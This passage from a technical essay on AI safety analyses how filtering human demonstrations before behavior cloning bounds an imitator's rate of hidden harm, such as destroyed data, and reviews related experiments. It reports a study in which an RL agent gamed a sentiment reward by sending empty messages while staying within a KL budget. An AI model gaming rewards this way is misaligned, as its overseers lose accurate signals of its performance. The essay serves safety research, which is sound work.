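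*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, proposes a system of this kind. A model first learns from human attempts, then repeatedly aims for the top 5% of the scores seen so far and adds its own attempts to the data, so the target rises. The post argues that bad new behavior would take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice and penalize it. But at 5%, a behavior can become 20 times as likely in each round. A high-scoring exploit that people use once in a million attempts could reach 16% of attempts after four rounds and 100% after five.

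The post suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human attempts. That helps less than it seems to. If a share h of the data is human and the model's current ratio is at most r, the next ratio is at most

(h + (1 − h) · r) / p.

With h = 50% and p = 5%, the ratio can still grow about tenfold per round, and the exploit takes over after six rounds instead of five. The ratio stays bounded only if the model's share of the data is smaller than p. For example, if the builder keeps the top 10% and the model supplies 5% of the data, the ratio cannot exceed 19.

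In the comments on Jermyn's post, the proposer of this system suggested using it to raise a model's performance gradually from an ordinary human level, but did not know whether that would be safer. Jermyn replied that gradual improvement might keep the model from suddenly switching to imitating a deceptive AI, but did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The p^(−k) cap supports this doubt, because it grows with every round, however small the change in each.

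Amin and colleagues restart training from the same original model in every round, which they found useful for avoiding drift. This stops errors in the model's parameters from building up, but the data still includes the robot's earlier attempts, so selection can compound across rounds. They report that one round often produced a large improvement. A builder who wants several rounds can avoid the compounding by recording new human sessions for each round and filtering only those.

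## Training the imitator: what survives function approximation

The limit of 1 in 1,000 on destroyed data applies to an imitator that reproduces the 10,000 kept sessions in exactly the right proportions. A trained network only approximates those proportions, and it also gives some probability to sessions that no administrator would produce. The density ratio of such a session is infinite, so the cap of 1/p no longer holds. A weaker limit still holds, and its strength depends on how closely the network matches the filtered distribution Q. This assumes that luck played no part in which sessions passed the filter, so that an exact clone would match Q.

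### What cloning penalizes

Let G(x) be the probability that the imitator generates session x. Cloning maximizes the average of log G(x) over the kept sessions. With unlimited data this is the same as minimizing

KL(Q‖G) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/G(x)),

an equivalence that Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, state for next-token training in general. The KL divergences in earlier sections mostly had the new distribution first and the base second. Here the data come first, which changes what the divergence measures.

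The divergence is infinite if people sometimes produce a session that the imitator never produces. A session that only the imitator produces has Q(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum and raises the divergence only by taking probability away from real sessions. If 1% of an imitator's sessions are of this kind and it otherwise copies Q perfectly, the divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, whether those sessions contain a misspelled comment or wipe a server.

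This limits the safety benefit that Brandfonbrener and colleagues see in cloning only demonstrated actions. The incentive to avoid undemonstrated actions is weak, and it doesn't grow with the damage they do.

The builder can't work out the divergence from the imitator's loss. The loss on held-out sessions is the divergence plus the loss that even a perfect imitator would have because people are partly unpredictable. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.49 nats per token, the divergence has fallen by 0.01 nats per token, but the builder still doesn't know how much remains.

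### Two limits on the imitator's harm

Suppose the hidden cost of a session lies between 0 and C. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that no event's probability can differ between Q and G by more than √(KL/2). The average cost can therefore differ by at most C times that amount. Adding the filter's own bound gives

E_G[c] ≤ E_D[c]/p + C · √(KL(Q‖G)/2).

For destroyed data, C is 1 and the first term is 1 in 1,000. If the divergence is 0.0002 nats per session, the second term is √0.0001, or 1 in 100. So even for a very accurate imitator, the allowance for extra harm is ten times the filter's limit.

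Longer sessions make this worse because a session's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the preceding human text. An imitator that diverges by 0.001 nats per token accumulates 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The second term is then 0.71, which is too large to be useful to the company.

A sharper bound uses the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

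h² = Σ (√Q(x) − √G(x))².

It is never larger than the KL divergence. Since G − Q equals (√G − √Q)(√G + √Q), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(E_G[c] − E_Q[c])² ≤ 2h² · (E_G[c²] + E_Q[c²]) ≤ 2C · h² · (E_G[c] + E_Q[c]).

The last step holds because c² is at most C · c when c lies between 0 and C. The square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors, so

E_G[c] − E_Q[c] ≤ C · h² + (E_G[c] + E_Q[c])/2,

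and rearranging gives

E_G[c] ≤ 3 · E_Q[c] + 2C · h².

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the same inequality with a slightly looser constant, 4 instead of 2. In the running example, the new bound is 0.003 + 0.0004 = 0.0034, compared with 0.011 from Pinsker's inequality. The new bound is lower because its error term is proportional to h², with no square root. But it never falls below three times the filter's limit, so Pinsker's bound is better when the divergence is under about 0.000008 nats.

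For a single event such as data loss, the builder can also work out the exact worst case. It is the highest rate r that satisfies

0.001 · log(0.001/r) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − r)) ≤ KL(Q‖G).

| Divergence per session, nats | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from Hellinger | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.42% | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| 0.0002 | 1.1% | 0.34% | 0.18% |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
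| 0.1 | 22% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | None | 64% |

At a divergence of 0.0002 nats per session, the true worst-case rate of destroyed data is less than twice the filter's limit. From about 0.01 nats upward, the worst-case rate is roughly equal to the divergence, because nearly all of the imitator's error could consist of destroying data. The worst-case rate stays within twice the filter's limit only if the divergence is below about 0.0003 nats per session, or 0.0000003 nats per token in a session of 1,000 tokens.

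Real networks probably spread their errors over many odd but harmless sessions. If one invented session in a thousand destroys data, a network that invents a tenth of its sessions adds 1 in 10,000 to the rate of data destruction. But this estimate relies on a guess about how a particular network fails, while the filter's bound required no guess about which sessions were harmful.

### Costs with no upper limit

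Both bounds contain C, and neither holds without it. Suppose that once in 10,000 runs an imitator produces a session unlike any in its training data, as costly as a million ordinary data losses. Its average cost is then at least 100 data losses per session, but this adds only about 0.0001 nats to the divergence, and would add no more if the session were as costly as a billion. The filter's bound doesn't need C, only a finite average cost under the base.

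Kwa and colleagues showed that a limit on KL divergence controls the average cost when costs have light tails. Their result doesn't help here because it puts the new distribution first in the divergence, and the limit here puts it second. Even if costs in the human record have light tails, the imitator can take disastrous actions that aren't in the record, and these can raise its average cost.

The missing condition appears in the general form of the Hellinger inequality, which *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) states for any quantity whose average square is finite under both distributions. A company can estimate that average for its administrators from their record, but it can't use the same record to estimate it for an imitator. It can instead limit the damage the imitator can do, for instance by giving it an account that can't reach the second copy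 of the backups. C is then the cost of losing everything the account can reach.

### How errors grow with the length of a session

Until recently, the standard analysis of behavior cloning implied that long tasks need far more data than short ones. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at a fraction e of the steps in human episodes. Over H steps, the chance that it makes at least one mistake is up to e · H. A single mistake may lead to the maximum loss, R, so the expected loss is up to R · e · H. If e is 1 in 1,000 and the task has 1,000 steps, this upper limit equals R, so the analysis doesn't rule out a total loss.

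Foster and colleagues removed the separate dependence on length by counting disagreements per episode. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they bound the probability that the imitator would disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of the two is in control, because their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement. Drifting into unfamiliar situations therefore can't add to it, because any drift begins with a disagreement that has already been counted. They show that the probability is at most 4h², so the expected loss is at most 4R · h².

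Their theorem holds for any reward with a limited total, including C minus the hidden cost. For such a demonstrator it therefore gives

E_G[c] ≤ E_Q[c] + 4C · h²,

which is 0.0018 in the running example. Data loss costs at most 1 however many commands a session contains, so length matters only through h².

When demonstrators vary their behavior, the loss gains a term of √(6σ² · h²), where σ² measures how much their varying choices affect the expected outcome. Since σ² is at most R², the loss still doesn't depend separately on length if the total is limited. The quadratic growth in the number of demonstrations mentioned earlier arises when the possible total grows with every step, which could happen if the total counts minutes of downtime but not if it records a single data loss.

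If one of M candidate models matches the demonstrators exactly, Foster and colleagues show that h² is at most 2 · log(M/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For log(M/δ) = 1,000, which is small for neural networks, 10,000 kept sessions give a bound of 0.2. Reaching 0.0002 would take 10 million sessions. Trained networks usually do better than this kind of bound predicts, but the theory can't guarantee the accuracy that a harm limit of 1 in 1,000 requires.

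M can also depend on the number of steps. If a model has separate parameters for each step, log M grows in proportion to the number of steps. Models that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, avoid this growth.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot by joystick, than when they are discrete, as in typing terminal commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system looks easy to control and the demonstrator is simple and smooth. With discrete tokens, errors grow at most polynomially. The paper also shows that cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. A strict filter on robot recordings might remove that spread by keeping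 only the smoothest attempts.

### When the model can't represent the demonstrators

The results that avoid growth with length assume that some setting of the network reproduces the demonstrators. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the network it copied, which is impossible when the demonstrators are people. For instance, an administrator may remember a warning from an hour ago, while the imitator's input includes only the latest part of the session.

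Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrators with that of the best model in the class. With ordinary next-token training, the trained model's error can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. They prove that the same is true of any objective that adds up separate losses for each token. A different method keeps the factor constant, but its comparisons between whole models are impractical to compute.

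*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small example. A model with one adjustable number has to cover two kinds of sequence, each H tokens long. The common kind consists of fair coin flips. The rare kind, which occurs once in H sequences, is all ones. With the number set to 0, the model reproduces the common kind exactly but fails on the rare kind. With it set to 1, the model does somewhat better on the rare kind but slightly biases every coin flip in the common kind.

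Failing on a rare sequence adds to the loss at each of its H tokens, which offsets the sequence's rarity. Training therefore selects the setting 1, which makes the model worse on common sequences. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0002 at 0 and about 0.06 at 1. If an imitator of the kept sessions had these distances, the sharper harm bound would rise from 0.34% to about 13%. More data wouldn't help, because training selects 1 even with unlimited data.

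Jiang and colleagues also give an efficient method that reduces the factor from H to the square root of H for a simple class of models with two possible tokens. When the model has many parameters, the method gives less weight to the few sequences that would otherwise influence training the most. They prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient method that returns a single model from the class can do substantially better in general.

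Xu and colleagues find that when error is measured by KL divergence, next-token training comes within a constant factor of the best model at any length, and only the error from limited data grows with H. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above are correct, but the KL guarantee is less useful for limiting harm because even the best model's divergence may be large. In the coin-flip example, it is at least 0.31 nats for every setting and every length. An imitator with that divergence from the kept sessions could destroy data about 27% of the time.

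### What fills the gaps

Builders usually take a language model already trained on a vast amount of general text and fine-tune it on the kept sessions, rather than train an imitator from scratch on 10,000 sessions. Fine-tuning changes the model most reliably in situations that appear in the kept sessions. Elsewhere, its behavior comes mostly from the earlier training, and the administrators in those sessions have little influence on it.

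Suppose a disk error comes up once in 20,000 sessions, and equally often in the sessions that pass the filter. There is a 61% chance that none of the 10,000 kept sessions contains it. In a million new tasks, the imitator will encounter the error about 50 times. It may then follow advice from a web forum in its original training data, including advice to reformat the disk. The company has audited how often its administrators destroy data, but it knows nothing about the people on that forum.

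One such error hardly matters, but many of them together can. If there are a thousand different situations this rare, and no session contains more than one, then 5% of sessions contain one of them, and about 3% contain one that is missing from the kept set. If the imitator destroys data in a tenth of those sessions, its overall rate is at least 3 in 1,000, three times the filter's limit. The filter worked correctly, and none of this harm came from the people it selected.

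The two-stage training described earlier, on all 100,000 sessions and then on the best 10,000, helps here because the chance that the full record lacks any given one of these situations is under 1%. When the best 10,000 don't cover a situation, the imitator can fall back on what it learned from ordinary administrators, as long as the second stage of training doesn't erase it.

The company can also let the imitator attempt tasks and ask administrators what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues prove that such questions, long thought to be the remedy for errors in long tasks, can't improve the guarantee for every class of models. They also construct cases where asking helps enormously. In one, the demonstrator's first decision is too complicated to learn from a reasonable number of recordings, but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. A person answering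 questions would show the imitator this correction, which is missing from recordings of successful sessions.

Another common measure is to exclude unlikely tokens when the model generates text. This removes many inventions, but it filters at every step, so the effect can compound. Keeping the most likely 99% of the probability at each of 1,000 tokens can make a session up to (1/0.99)^1,000, or about 23,000, times as likely. Rare harms will probably become rarer because the method favors common tokens, but the proof no longer guarantees this. A harmful session made up entirely of ordinary-looking commands could become more frequent.

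### Why a model of people is a weaker base than people

The imitator's departures from human behavior matter even more if the builder later optimizes it with reinforcement learning. The usual KL penalty keeps the agent near the imitator, and developers hope this also keeps it near human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying near the imitator may not keep the agent near human behavior.

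Their first point is that if people and an agent each have a small divergence from the same imitator, the agent's divergence from people can still be large. Suppose people never wipe a server, but the imitator does so once in 10,000 sessions. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.0001 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

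Optimization can then make an error introduced by the imitator more frequent. Choosing the best of ten attempts could result in a wiped server in up to 1 in 1,000 sessions. An agent within 2.303 nats of the imitator could wipe one in nearly a third of sessions, by the same calculation as for the administrators' own rare mistakes. Filtering recordings before training avoids this amplification because the selection is applied to human actions, not to the imitator's outputs. This is a strong reason to select from the human recordings and not optimize the trained model.

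The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the record, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue a high score by any means. The second program is only slightly longer, because it adds just a description of the event, the score and the search. The record can't reduce its weight relative to the first, because both have made the same predictions so far.

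The imitator must therefore give the second hypothesis some weight. An agent can wait for the unprecedented event and then behave as that hypothesis predicts. This adds a KL divergence of at most about the extra length of the program. If that is 30 bits, the total added is roughly 21 nats, however long the agent goes on afterward. This holds no matter how carefully the demonstrators behaved. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

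No real network is such an imitator, so they tested whether a similar effect appears in practice. They used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each reply was, and the agent received that score as its reward. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

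With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. These tended to produce empty replies, which the sentiment model rated as neutral and worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it fell into the same pattern less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

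With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that happens in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one human teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a hesitant student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its measured distance from the model suggested. The silences were about as frequent or more frequent in longer episodes with the same total allowance, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

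The experiment tests only part of the theorem. Silence was a simple behavior that happened to score well, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. But the experiment does show that reinforcement learning can find a simple pattern to which an imitator assigns low probability, and which people would probably avoid, and make it routine.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues also describe an imitator that would avoid the problem. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator stops and asks a person. If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never takes an action more often than the demonstrator would.

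This would restore the original guarantee if applied to the kept sessions. G(x) would be at most Q(x), which is at most D(x)/p. The harm from sessions that the imitator completes alone would then average at most E_D[c]/p, with no error term and no need for an upper limit on harm. If the class of models includes the true demonstrator, the builder can make the chance of wrongly excluding it as small as desired by keeping a larger set of models, but the imitator will then request help more often. Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

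Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. One could approximate it by training several networks on the kept sessions and using the lowest probability that any of them gives to each token. If five networks gave a deletion command probabilities of 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.01%, the combined imitator would use 0.01%. But the networks would have to agree very closely. If disagreement left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator would ask for help in practically every session of 1,000 tokens. At 0.01% per token, it would ask in about one session in ten.

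Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend such a group of networks where catastrophes are possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers all the plausible models. That would be hard to show for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If none of the kept sessions contains a certain disk error, all five networks may have learned the same bad advice about it, and the imitator would then have no reason to ask because the networks would agree.

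## What experiments with filtered demonstrations have found

Researchers have mostly tested filtering as a way to raise scores. It often does, especially when the recordings vary widely in quality. But trained agents produced most of the recordings, and the studies rarely measured harm that the score left out, so the studies are better evidence about when filtering improves performance than about whether the cost bound holds in practice.

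### Recordings of trained agents

When Chen and colleagues introduced top-percent cloning in 2021, they tested it on four simulated control tasks and four Atari games, using each task's own reward as the score. For the control tasks, one kind of recording came from a single agent of middling skill, and the other contained everything an agent did while learning to reach that level, including its early failures. The Atari recordings also came from an agent that was still learning.

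| Recordings | Clone all | Best 40% | Best 25% | Best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, one agent of middling skill | 60.7 | 61.4 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Control tasks, an agent while learning | 18.6 | 37.5 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| Breakout | 138.9 | 108.2 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 17.3 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 72.7 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first two rows are averages over the four control tasks, where 100 is an expert's score. In the Atari games, 100 is a professional player's score.

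Filtering made no difference when the recordings came from a single agent. Its best episodes were probably lucky, and a clone can't reproduce luck. When the recordings came from a learning agent, keeping the best tenth nearly tripled the score, because the recordings came from many versions of the agent, some much better than others. This fits the earlier suggestion to rank administrators instead of sessions, since differences in skill carry over to the imitator.

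In the Atari games, cloning all the recordings beat cloning the top tenth every time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, since they used only 1% of the available recordings. That was still 500,000 steps, while the learning-agent recordings for the control tasks had between 25,000 and 400,000. How many demonstrations a filter must leave therefore depends heavily on the task. Atari agents have to learn from images, which probably takes more examples.

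A smaller experiment shows how close a trained network can come to the cap on the density ratio. The agent scored only if it picked up a key in one room, crossed a second room and reached a door in a third. The recordings were of random actions, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. Cloning every episode gave a success rate of about 1.5%. Cloning only the successes gave 69.9% with 1,000 recorded episodes, of which about 31 would have been successes, and 95.1% with 10,000.

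Keeping 3.1% of the recorded episodes caps the density ratio at 32, and the better clone succeeded 31 times as often as the random agent. If one in ten successful episodes had also contained unnoticed harm, that harm would have occurred in about 1 in 320 recorded episodes, and the clone would probably have repeated it in nearly a tenth of its runs.

### Filtering compared with keeping everything

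In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared top-tenth cloning with a method that keeps every episode. Their method gives high-scoring episodes more weight and takes the desired score as an extra input. It also trains the model to stay close to recorded behavior when the desired score is higher than any in the data. The nine datasets again came from trained agents, and they took the figures for top-tenth cloning from an earlier study.

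| Recordings | Clone the top tenth | Keep and weight everything |
|---|---|---|
| One agent of middling skill | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| An agent while learning | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| Half from a middling agent, half from an expert | 104.3 | 102.9 |
| Average | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The simpler method performs slightly worse on average, and nearly all of the gap comes from the learning agent's recorded episodes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that even the best tenth of those episodes is too varied for plain cloning to learn from.

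The method's weights are less attractive to a builder who cares about rare harms. The method sorts episodes into 20 groups by score and gives extra weight to groups with few episodes. With the published settings, an episode in a very rare group can get about 50 times the weight of one in a group that holds half the data, not counting the extra weight for high scores. If a few administrators reached unusually high scores by doing something harmful, their sessions would get both kinds of extra weight. The builder could calculate the highest density ratio and clip the weights, as with exponential weighting.

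Nguyen and colleagues also tried filtering before training a model that takes the desired score as an input. Filtering lowered the model's average score from 64.6 to 56.5. On one dataset, where half the recordings came from an expert, the score fell from 83.4 to 46.0. They attribute the decline to the loss of data, which makes the results less stable. Adding training that keeps the model close to recorded behavior prevented most of the decline, but the model still did slightly better without the filter (73.1 compared with 71.8). Anyone conditioning on scores should probably keep the low-scoring sessions, since the model uses them to learn what distinguishes good work from bad.

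### Finding a few good actions among many bad ones

Ranking whole episodes can't help much if good actions are scattered through mostly bad episodes. Grigsby and Qi tested filters that judge each action separately on this kind of data. They trained agents on simulated control tasks, recorded the agents at different stages of training, and mixed the recordings in different proportions. A learned model scored each action by its estimated advantage.

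In the hardest mixtures, 6.5 million steps came from agents that averaged below 400 points out of 1,000. One version also included 100,000 expert steps and some steps of intermediate quality, and the other had no steps from better agents.

| Task and recordings | Clone everything | Keep actions with positive advantage | Same filter, with the best actions sampled more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, some expert steps | 69 | 502 | 828 |
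| Reacher, some expert steps | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Quadruped, some expert steps | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Walker, poor agents only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Reacher, poor agents only | 26 | 936 | 945 |
| Quadruped, poor agents only | 101 | 393 | 746 |

On the Reacher task, training on filtered recordings of agents that averaged below 400 produced an agent that scored above 900. The agent stitched together good parts of different episodes, which filters that keep or discard whole episodes can't make it do. An agent this much better than its demonstrators routinely combines actions that they rarely combined, so how often they caused some unmeasured harm would be a poor guide to how often the agent would cause it.

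Clean data was not always better. When half of the Reacher steps came from experts and the other half from agents nearly as good, the basic filter scored only 451, and its scores varied widely between runs. The noisy set was more than four times as large and probably contained more of the awkward situations a learner gets into.

Grigsby and Qi chose a cutoff over exponential weights because they found no version of exponential weighting that was a safe default. They tried nine versions, with different constants and ways of rescaling the advantages, on three other tasks. The version that came first on one task, with 4,509 points, came last on another, with 26. The cutoff needs no such constant, since it depends only on whether the estimated advantage is above zero.

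They also tested a deliberately misleading record in a version of Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Nine tenths of the recorded actions showed the worst possible behavior, nearly reaching the top and then turning back. The basic filter failed because its scorer had learned to overrate those actions. Sampling the best-rated actions more often solved the task, but results still varied widely. The cost bound would not help here, because the harmful behavior made up 90% of the base distribution.

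### Keeping examples of recovery

A filter that keeps only excellent episodes may remove the examples that show how to recover from a mistake. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, address this by judging actions by where they lead. They start with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality, and then:

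1. Train a classifier to recognize situations like those in the expert set.
2. Search the mixed set for moments when the demonstrator reached such a situation.
3. Keep the actions that came shortly before, even if no expert ever took them.
4. Clone the expert demonstrations and the selected actions together, using weights to limit interference between them.

Yue and colleagues tested the idea that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should return to one where it knows what an expert would do. They report that a method based on this idea outperformed existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmark tasks, typically by a factor of two to five.

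For the company's administrators, this could recover sessions in which someone made an error and repaired it. It could also select the wrong actions. For example, deleting the backups leaves plenty of free disk space, which careful administrators also end up with. If the description of the situation omits the backups, the classifier will classify the deletion as a useful way back to normal work. The weights would also have to count toward the cap on the density ratio.

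### Human demonstrations and robots

The experiments with human recordings are much smaller. In the pen task described earlier, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had only 25 human episodes. Models conditioned on the score did better there than plain or top-percent cloning. Methods that estimate the value of each action were often unstable on these episodes but did well on a version of the task with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

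Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried four settings for each method and reported the best result. A builder can pick the best setting this way only by running several imitators in the real environment, where they may cause harm. The record is also far too small to provide evidence about rare harms. If people did something harmful in 1 episode in 10,000, only about 1 in 400 sets of 25 episodes would contain an example.

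In another experiment, they recorded a point drifting at random around a plane, mostly toward the upper right, and scored its paths in three ways. The first rule, described earlier, penalized a ring around the goal. The second gave points only inside the goal, and the third also gave partial credit for being near it. Models conditioned on the score failed completely under the first rule and struggled under the second, but did well under the third. Since the drifting behavior was the same each time, the difference came from the scorer. Top-percent cloning ranks episodes by the same totals, so it depends on the scorer in much the same way.

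Robot builders often filter by success alone. The SayCan project, for example, collected 276,000 episodes and kept the 12,000 that succeeded, about 4.3%, which caps the density ratio at 23. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of waste, because a failed attempt may contain many good steps. A robot arm might grasp a cabinet handle correctly and then fail to open the door.

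Wu and colleagues' method cuts each failed attempt into short segments and compares them with segments from successful attempts, using features a neural network learned from both. Segments that closely resemble a successful one go back into the training set with a lower weight. They first tested the method in simulation, with demonstrations from trained agents.

| Simulated task | Clone expert episodes only | Add selected segments |
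|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Stack two cubes | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Pick up varied objects | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| Fill a beaker | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| Hang a noodle on a stick | 16.0% | 28.4% |

Reusing imperfect data carelessly was often worse than discarding it. Wu and colleagues also tested ten other methods that learned from all the demonstrations. On a cube-picking task, none of them beat simple behavioral cloning on the expert episodes, which succeeded 82.6% of the time. Three of the ten succeeded less than a third of the time.

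The researchers then recorded people using a real robot arm on five tasks, with 30 successful and 70 failed attempts at each. Keeping only the successes means p = 30%, so an exact imitator could do any unmeasured harm at most 3.3 times as often as the people did. Adding segments of the failed attempts that resembled successful ones raised the success rate on every task. This filter would still miss some useful parts of the failures. For example, if an operator ended an attempt by letting go of a box that was about to tip over, the filter would discard that decision because no successful attempt resembles it.

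Success rate was the only measure of performance, so these results provide no evidence about collisions or damaged objects. They also don't show that a builder should always filter, since Amin and colleagues got slightly better results on one task by cloning every human demonstration.

### Language models

In the two studies of human-written text described earlier, Gao found that moderate filtering helps language models, but Mohri and colleagues found that large models do best without it. Both studies used text from many unidentified writers and measured what the trained model knew or could predict. Neither tested whether a model trained on the best human answers also repeats the writers' rare harmful behavior more often.

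Recent work on reasoning uses a different kind of base. Qin and Springenberg used importance weights to fine-tune a language model on a small curated set of worked solutions. The model solved 66.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, and 64.1% of the science questions in the GPQA test. They report that this was better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 66.7% is 20 correct answers, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

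*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later tested the same method, with the same limits on the weights, as a baseline for a different technique. The method scored 17.64% on the 2024 AIME and 20.31% on the 2025 AIME. Scores depend heavily on the starting model and the training examples, so these lower results don't contradict the original 66.7%, but they do mean that it can't be credited to the weighting alone.

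The curated examples in these experiments usually contain reasoning written by other language models. The bound on harm is then a multiple of the rate at which those models cause harm, and a good score on math problems provides almost no information about that rate.

### Tests of the bound itself

Carey's 2019 experiments come closest to testing a quantilizer built from human demonstrations. The experiments used human game recordings ranked by a deliberately flawed score. According to *quantilizers*, the experiments' code repository, the agent earned more true reward in all three games than either a plain imitator or a standard reinforcement learning agent.

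This is good evidence that filtering can raise performance without the exploits that full optimization finds. But comparing average true reward doesn't test the bound. An agent could beat both alternatives while doing a rare harm 50 times as often as people do, if its better play outweighed the damage. To test the bound, researchers would need to measure how often the harm occurs in the human record and in the imitator's runs, then check whether the imitator does it at most 1/p times as often as people do.

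The gridworld experiment by Everitt and colleagues, described earlier, allows a rough check of this kind, though its base was an even choice among 25 tiles and involved no people. In the version with four good tiles, a quantilizer whose threshold lies between the rewards of the empty tiles (0.1) and the good ones (0.9) chooses evenly among the good tiles and the corrupt one. The corrupt tile makes up 4% of the base, and keeping five of the 25 tiles means p = 20%, so the bound on how often the agent chooses the corrupt tile is 4% / 20% = 20%. The agent reaches this bound exactly, because it chooses evenly among five tiles.

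The expected true reward is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to what the agents earned (0.67 to 0.77). With only one good tile, the same calculation gives 0.45, more than the agents earned (0.05 to 0.38), perhaps because of a few unlucky runs. Even the closer match mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the program sampled directly from the top fraction instead of training a network to imitate it.

No published experiment appears to test the bound on a network trained on filtered human demonstrations, using a harm that the scorer can't detect. A small test would need little new equipment. Suppose people using a robot arm knock something over in 6 of 100 attempts, and the builder keeps the 30 successful attempts. Under the bound, an exact imitator would knock something over in at most 20% of its runs. Counting these accidents in all the attempts, in the successful ones and in the trained network's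 runs would show how much of any increase came from the filter and how much from the network's errors.

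## Checking a finished imitator against the bound

No published experiment settles how well trained imitators stay within the bound, so a builder has to check each one. The company wants to know whether its imitator destroys data more than ten times as often as the administrators do. It can do some of this checking on the recordings before training anything.

### Inspecting the kept sessions

The simplest check is to have experts read a random sample of the kept sessions and look for damage. If the true rate of harm is r, the chance that m sessions contain none is (1 − r)^m. Setting this to 5% gives

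r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

If the experts find no harm in m sessions, the rate of harm is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a sample of more than 30.

The experts should read kept sessions, since that gives a tighter limit for the same work. In the earlier audit example, finding no harm in 3,000 sessions from the whole record limits the rate of harm in the top tenth only to below 1 in 100. Finding none in 3,000 kept sessions limits it to below 1 in 1,000.

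Reading every session doesn't lower the limit either. If all N recorded sessions are clean, the base rate is below 3/N, which the factor of 1/p raises to 3/(pN). Reading only the pN kept sessions gives the same limit, 3 in 10,000 for the company, with a tenth of the work. The full audit does remain valid if the company later changes its scorer, however.

If the experts find one harmful session in 3,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 630, and if they find three, it rises to about 1 in 390. These limits use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. The more familiar interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, is useless here because it has zero width when the experts find no harmful sessions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals fail on small tests of language models and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

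The rule also assumes that the experts recognize harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the company's experts notice only half of the destructive sessions, the limit doubles to 6/m. The company can measure the share they notice by mixing in sessions from known incidents and counting how many the experts catch.

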